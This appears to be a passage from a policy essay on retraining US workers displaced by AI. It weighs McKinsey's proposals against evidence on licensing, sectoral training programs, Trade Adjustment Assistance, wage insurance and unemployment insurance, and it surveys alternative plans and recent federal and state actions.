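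Some health care rules could be loosened without apparent harm to patients. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Kleiner and other economists studied state laws on nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can do some of a doctor's work. A routine checkup for a child cost 3 to 16 percent more where the laws were stricter, and they found no sign that stricter laws reduced infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Loosening these laws lets qualified nurses do more, but it doesn't make it any quicker for a billing clerk to become a nurse.

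Something similar is true of laws that recognize licenses from other states. Johnson and Kleiner found in 2020 that people in occupations with state-specific exams were 36 percent less likely to move between states than other workers. Recognition helps a licensed nurse who moves from Ohio to Texas, but not a mail sorter who has never held a license.

For people changing occupation, shorter requirements would help more. Federal rules require at least 75 hours of training for home health aides who work for Medicare agencies. A state that requires 150 hours could halve its requirement and still meet the federal one. R Street Institute's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways*, published in June 2026, describes growing public investment in routes to jobs that need more than high school but less than a four-year degree. A state that invests in these routes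 without changing its licensing rules may be paying for unnecessary training hours.

Stackable credentials let people spread the cost of their education over time. A clerk could take a short course in medical records, work for a year as a medical secretary, and later count the course toward an associate degree. In a study of Virginia's community colleges, Meyer, Bird and Castleman (2020) found that earning a second credential raised employment by about four percentage points and wages by about 7 percent. Only people who go back for the second credential gain from it, and someone with a job and children may never find the time.

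### Which training works

Of McKinsey's proposals, courses designed around employers' needs have the best evidence. Economists call these sectoral programs. They pick an industry with many openings, screen applicants, teach technical and workplace skills, help with problems such as childcare, and work with employers to place graduates.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) reviews several randomized trials of such programs. Each trial chose among suitable applicants by lottery, so those who got a place and those who didn't should have differed only in the training. The programs raised earnings by roughly 10 to 40 percent. Most of the gain came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, as McKinsey's forecast requires.

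The gains can also last. Project QUEST in San Antonio trains people mainly for health care jobs and pays for much of their schooling. In *Nine Year Gains* (2019), Roder and Elliott followed 410 applicants and found that, nine years later, those who won a place were earning about $5,000 a year more than those who did not.

However, the programs in these trials turned away many applicants who lacked basic skills or seemed unlikely to finish, and most participants were low-paid or young. A 52-year-old packager who has just lost a job of 20 years may gain less from the same course and has fewer working years left to use it. Leibenluft (2026) notes in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that the programs also need strong local demand for the workers they train.

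Ordinary public training has done worse. In a large randomized trial that Mathematica ran for the Department of Labor in 28 local areas, offering people training funds did not raise their earnings within 30 months. Many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, so the trial mainly shows that the extra money led to little additional training that raised earnings. Personal help from a career counselor had better results than the offer of funds.

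The longest American record of retraining displaced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost their jobs to imports. Leibenluft, who worked in the Biden and Obama administrations, reviews half a century of evaluations of the program in a study for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group. The two most important recent evaluations reached opposite conclusions.

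Mathematica's 2012 evaluation compared participants with other unemployed people. Participants earned less while they were training and had only about caught up after four years. Mathematica also counted the cost of services and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) used a better comparison. Some federal investigators approved many more applications from the same industry than others did, so whether a worker got help depended partly on which investigator handled the application. Hyman used 20 years of census data to compare workers assigned to lenient investigators with those assigned to strict ones. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 in income during training but earned $50,000 more over ten years.

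Hyman's result is more convincing because people who seek retraining may differ from other unemployed people in ways that a simple comparison misses. The 2012 evaluation also ended just as participants had caught up, and it covered the Great Recession, when even well-trained people struggled to find work. But Hyman found that the gains faded in states where training was short, which weakens the case for relying on quick credentials.

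Published earnings data should help people choose between courses, but so far they have mostly helped those who needed help least. Hurwitz and Smith (2018) found that after the federal government put graduates' earnings online, a college whose reported earnings were 10 percent higher received 2.4 percent more test scores from applicants. Nearly all of the response came from students at well-funded high schools. A laid-off dishwasher would probably need someone to go through the figures with them in person.

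The evidence is weakest for tax breaks. The Netherlands once gave companies an extra deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Leuven and Oosterbeek found in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (2004) that workers just over 40 got more training than those just under, but only because employers had delayed training until workers turned 40. A tax break for retraining could easily pay American companies for courses they would have run anyway.

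### Reaching 770,000 people a year

Even good programs have been tiny compared with the 770,000 people a year who would have to change occupational groups under McKinsey's forecast.

| | People per year |
|---|---|
| Moves to a different occupational group in McKinsey's forecast | 770,000 |
| Workers covered by Trade Adjustment Assistance, 2004–06 | About 130,000 |
| Workers who entered training under that program, 2004–06 | Fewer than 50,000 |
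| Extra hires without a degree after employers dropped requirements | About 97,000 |

Training everyone who crosses into a new group would take at least 15 times as many places as Trade Adjustment Assistance filled, though some people would learn the new job at work and not need a place. The program was too small even for its own purpose of helping workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as two million jobs in the early and mid-2000s.

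Money is probably not the main obstacle. Year Up, one of the most successful sectoral programs, cost about $28,000 per participant. At that price, training 770,000 people would cost $22 billion a year. Replacing six months of pay for workers who earn $36,000 a year would add $14 billion. The total, $36 billion a year, is around 0.1 percent of US GDP.

Quality is harder to secure with money, because sectoral programs depend on experienced staff and on employers who trust them. Trials of these programs each covered hundreds or a few thousand people. If every community college opened one in the same year, many would lack experienced staff and employers' trust. The first graduates of a local course for medical secretaries may also fill the openings that the next class needs.

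Past programs failed largely because they kept people out. For more than six years after Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, officials approved none of the 26 applications. The approval rate reached 81 percent in 1980, then fell below 15 percent the next year under President Reagan. Workers who qualified often waited months or years for help.

A program for people who lose their jobs to AI would have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. A worker who lost a job to trade could at least point to imported steel. If a water company lays off two clerks in a year when it buys new software and its revenue falls, nobody can tell which change caused the layoffs. Leibenluft recommends making workers in high-risk occupations automatically eligible and improving help for all displaced workers, whatever the cause.

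### Paying people while they move

Catlin recognizes that many workers can't afford months without wages, but the remedies Catlin lists for governments, subsidized education and tax incentives, mostly lower the price of a course. In the earlier six-month example, fees were $3,000 and lost wages were $18,000, so even free tuition would remove only a seventh of the cost. A tax credit that arrives months later also doesn't help workers pay rent during the course.

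Displaced workers often have to accept lower pay, and wage insurance replaces part of what they lose. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version that paid workers over 50 half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A billing clerk who had earned $52,000 and became a medical secretary at $44,000 would have received $4,000 a year, which would have reduced the immediate pay cut from about 15 percent to about 8 percent.

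Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with those just too young. According to Leibenluft, they found that the insurance raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years and raised cumulative earnings by $18,000 over four years. They also estimated that it paid for itself, because people who go back to work sooner pay taxes and draw fewer benefits.

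The evidence for wage insurance is unusually good, and the policy suits the mid-career workers whom retraining helps least. But the result comes from a small program and people close to 50, so it may not hold for everyone. If a million workers had wage insurance, some would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Wage insurance is still the most obvious omission from McKinsey's list.

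Unemployment insurance reaches far more people, but it is poorly suited to those changing occupations. States generally require claimants to look for work unless they are in approved training, so a clerk who enrolls in an unapproved course may lose benefits. *Business Plan for America*, from the business leaders' group Leadership Now, recommends changing eligibility and the length of benefits to allow for retraining and career changes. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for stronger benefits for people who lose a job for any reason. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that widespread job displacement would also require other policies.

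### Alternative plans, and the case for McKinsey's

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth published its own five-part plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, in November 2026. The plan argues that nobody knows how fast or how large the disruption will be, but that this is no excuse for failing to help workers now. In a study the center published in March, ahead of its detailed recommendations, Leibenluft sets out the principles that assistance for displaced workers should grow with job losses, arrive quickly and give workers a say in what happens to them. McKinsey takes the displacement as given and asks how to move people into other work, while Leibenluft would also try to reduce the displacement, for example by removing tax incentives to replace workers with machines.

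Worker bargaining power is the largest difference. In the 1960s, unions and employers negotiated automation funds to help workers whose jobs were disappearing. The fund at Armour, a meatpacking company, struggled at first but later combined retraining with help to relocate. Leibenluft writes that such funds eased the losses but did not reverse them. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti is surprised that policymakers have offered so few ideas for giving workers influence over how employers introduce AI.

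*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes rebuilding that influence through the safety net. Workers who lost their jobs could choose between the state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or similar organization, which would pay benefits, arrange retraining and help them find work. Payroll contributions would follow the worker. Union membership has fallen from about a third of the workforce in the 1950s to a tenth, and Hertel-Fernandez expects the funds to bring people back into contact with unions. In Sweden and Denmark, where unions have long been linked to unemployment funds, membership is much higher. But American unions would have to build a national service from a small base, and Congress would have to pass a law that most employers would fight.

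Other proposals draw on both approaches. Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, want more apprenticeships and AI teaching, as well as better unemployment insurance and federal wage insurance. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, estimates the cost of insurance against AI-related disruption. Sperling (2026), a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects in *On AI* to plans that would only give every American a share of AI's profits, because such plans accept permanent joblessness. He wants full employment to be the goal.

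McKinsey's emphasis has advantages. Dropping an unnecessary degree requirement costs the government nothing and doesn't need congressional approval. If the country has more jobs than workers in 2035, as McKinsey forecasts, helping people qualify for those jobs will do more good than supporting them outside work, because income support can't fill vacancies in fields such as nursing. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* similarly recommends targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping intervention, on the grounds that AI will affect some workers much more than others.

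The argument for retraining depends on there being enough jobs. If employers displace half of the automated hours instead of 38 percent, growth would no longer replace all the lost jobs, and retraining would mostly change who gets the openings. Unemployment insurance would still pay out, and spending on it would rise automatically as more people lost work. Nobody can yet tell which case is more likely, so it makes sense to build the insurance first and expand training programs as they prove effective. Leibenluft advises providing both together for most workers, but says older workers may do better with wage insurance than with another course.

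### What governments have done

The training half of McKinsey's list is already part of federal policy. In July 2025 Congress created Workforce Pell Grants, which from July 2026 extend the main federal grant for low-income students to job-training courses lasting 8 to 15 weeks. The law's requirements are close to what McKinsey wants from colleges. Courses must lead to a stackable credential, at least 70 percent of students must finish, and at least 70 percent of those who finish must find work. The law also ties the tuition colleges may charge to their graduates' earnings. However, the grants are far too small to replace a worker's wages, and Hyman's results give reason to check whether the gains from such short courses last.

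President Trump also ordered federal departments in April 2025 to plan for more than a million new apprentices a year. If a third of those places went to people leaving shrinking occupations, they would cover over two-fifths of the annual moves between occupational groups. But apprenticeships have mostly served young people entering construction trades, and it would be unusual for a 50-year-old cashier to apply for one.

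Some states are changing how they hire. In January 2024, Massachusetts governor Maura Healey told state agencies to focus on skills rather than degrees. *Massachusetts is already putting its untapped talent to work* (Jones, 2026) describes a wider effort to remove obstacles to getting and keeping a job. Jones runs the state's labor department, so this is the administration's own account. As a large employer, the state could publish how many people without degrees it has hired since the order.

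Support for displaced workers has instead shrunk. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, and the program now serves only people approved before then. Its wage insurance, which performed well in Hyman, Kovak and Leive's study, closed to new applicants at the same time. The second Trump administration has proposed ending Trade Adjustment Assistance altogether.
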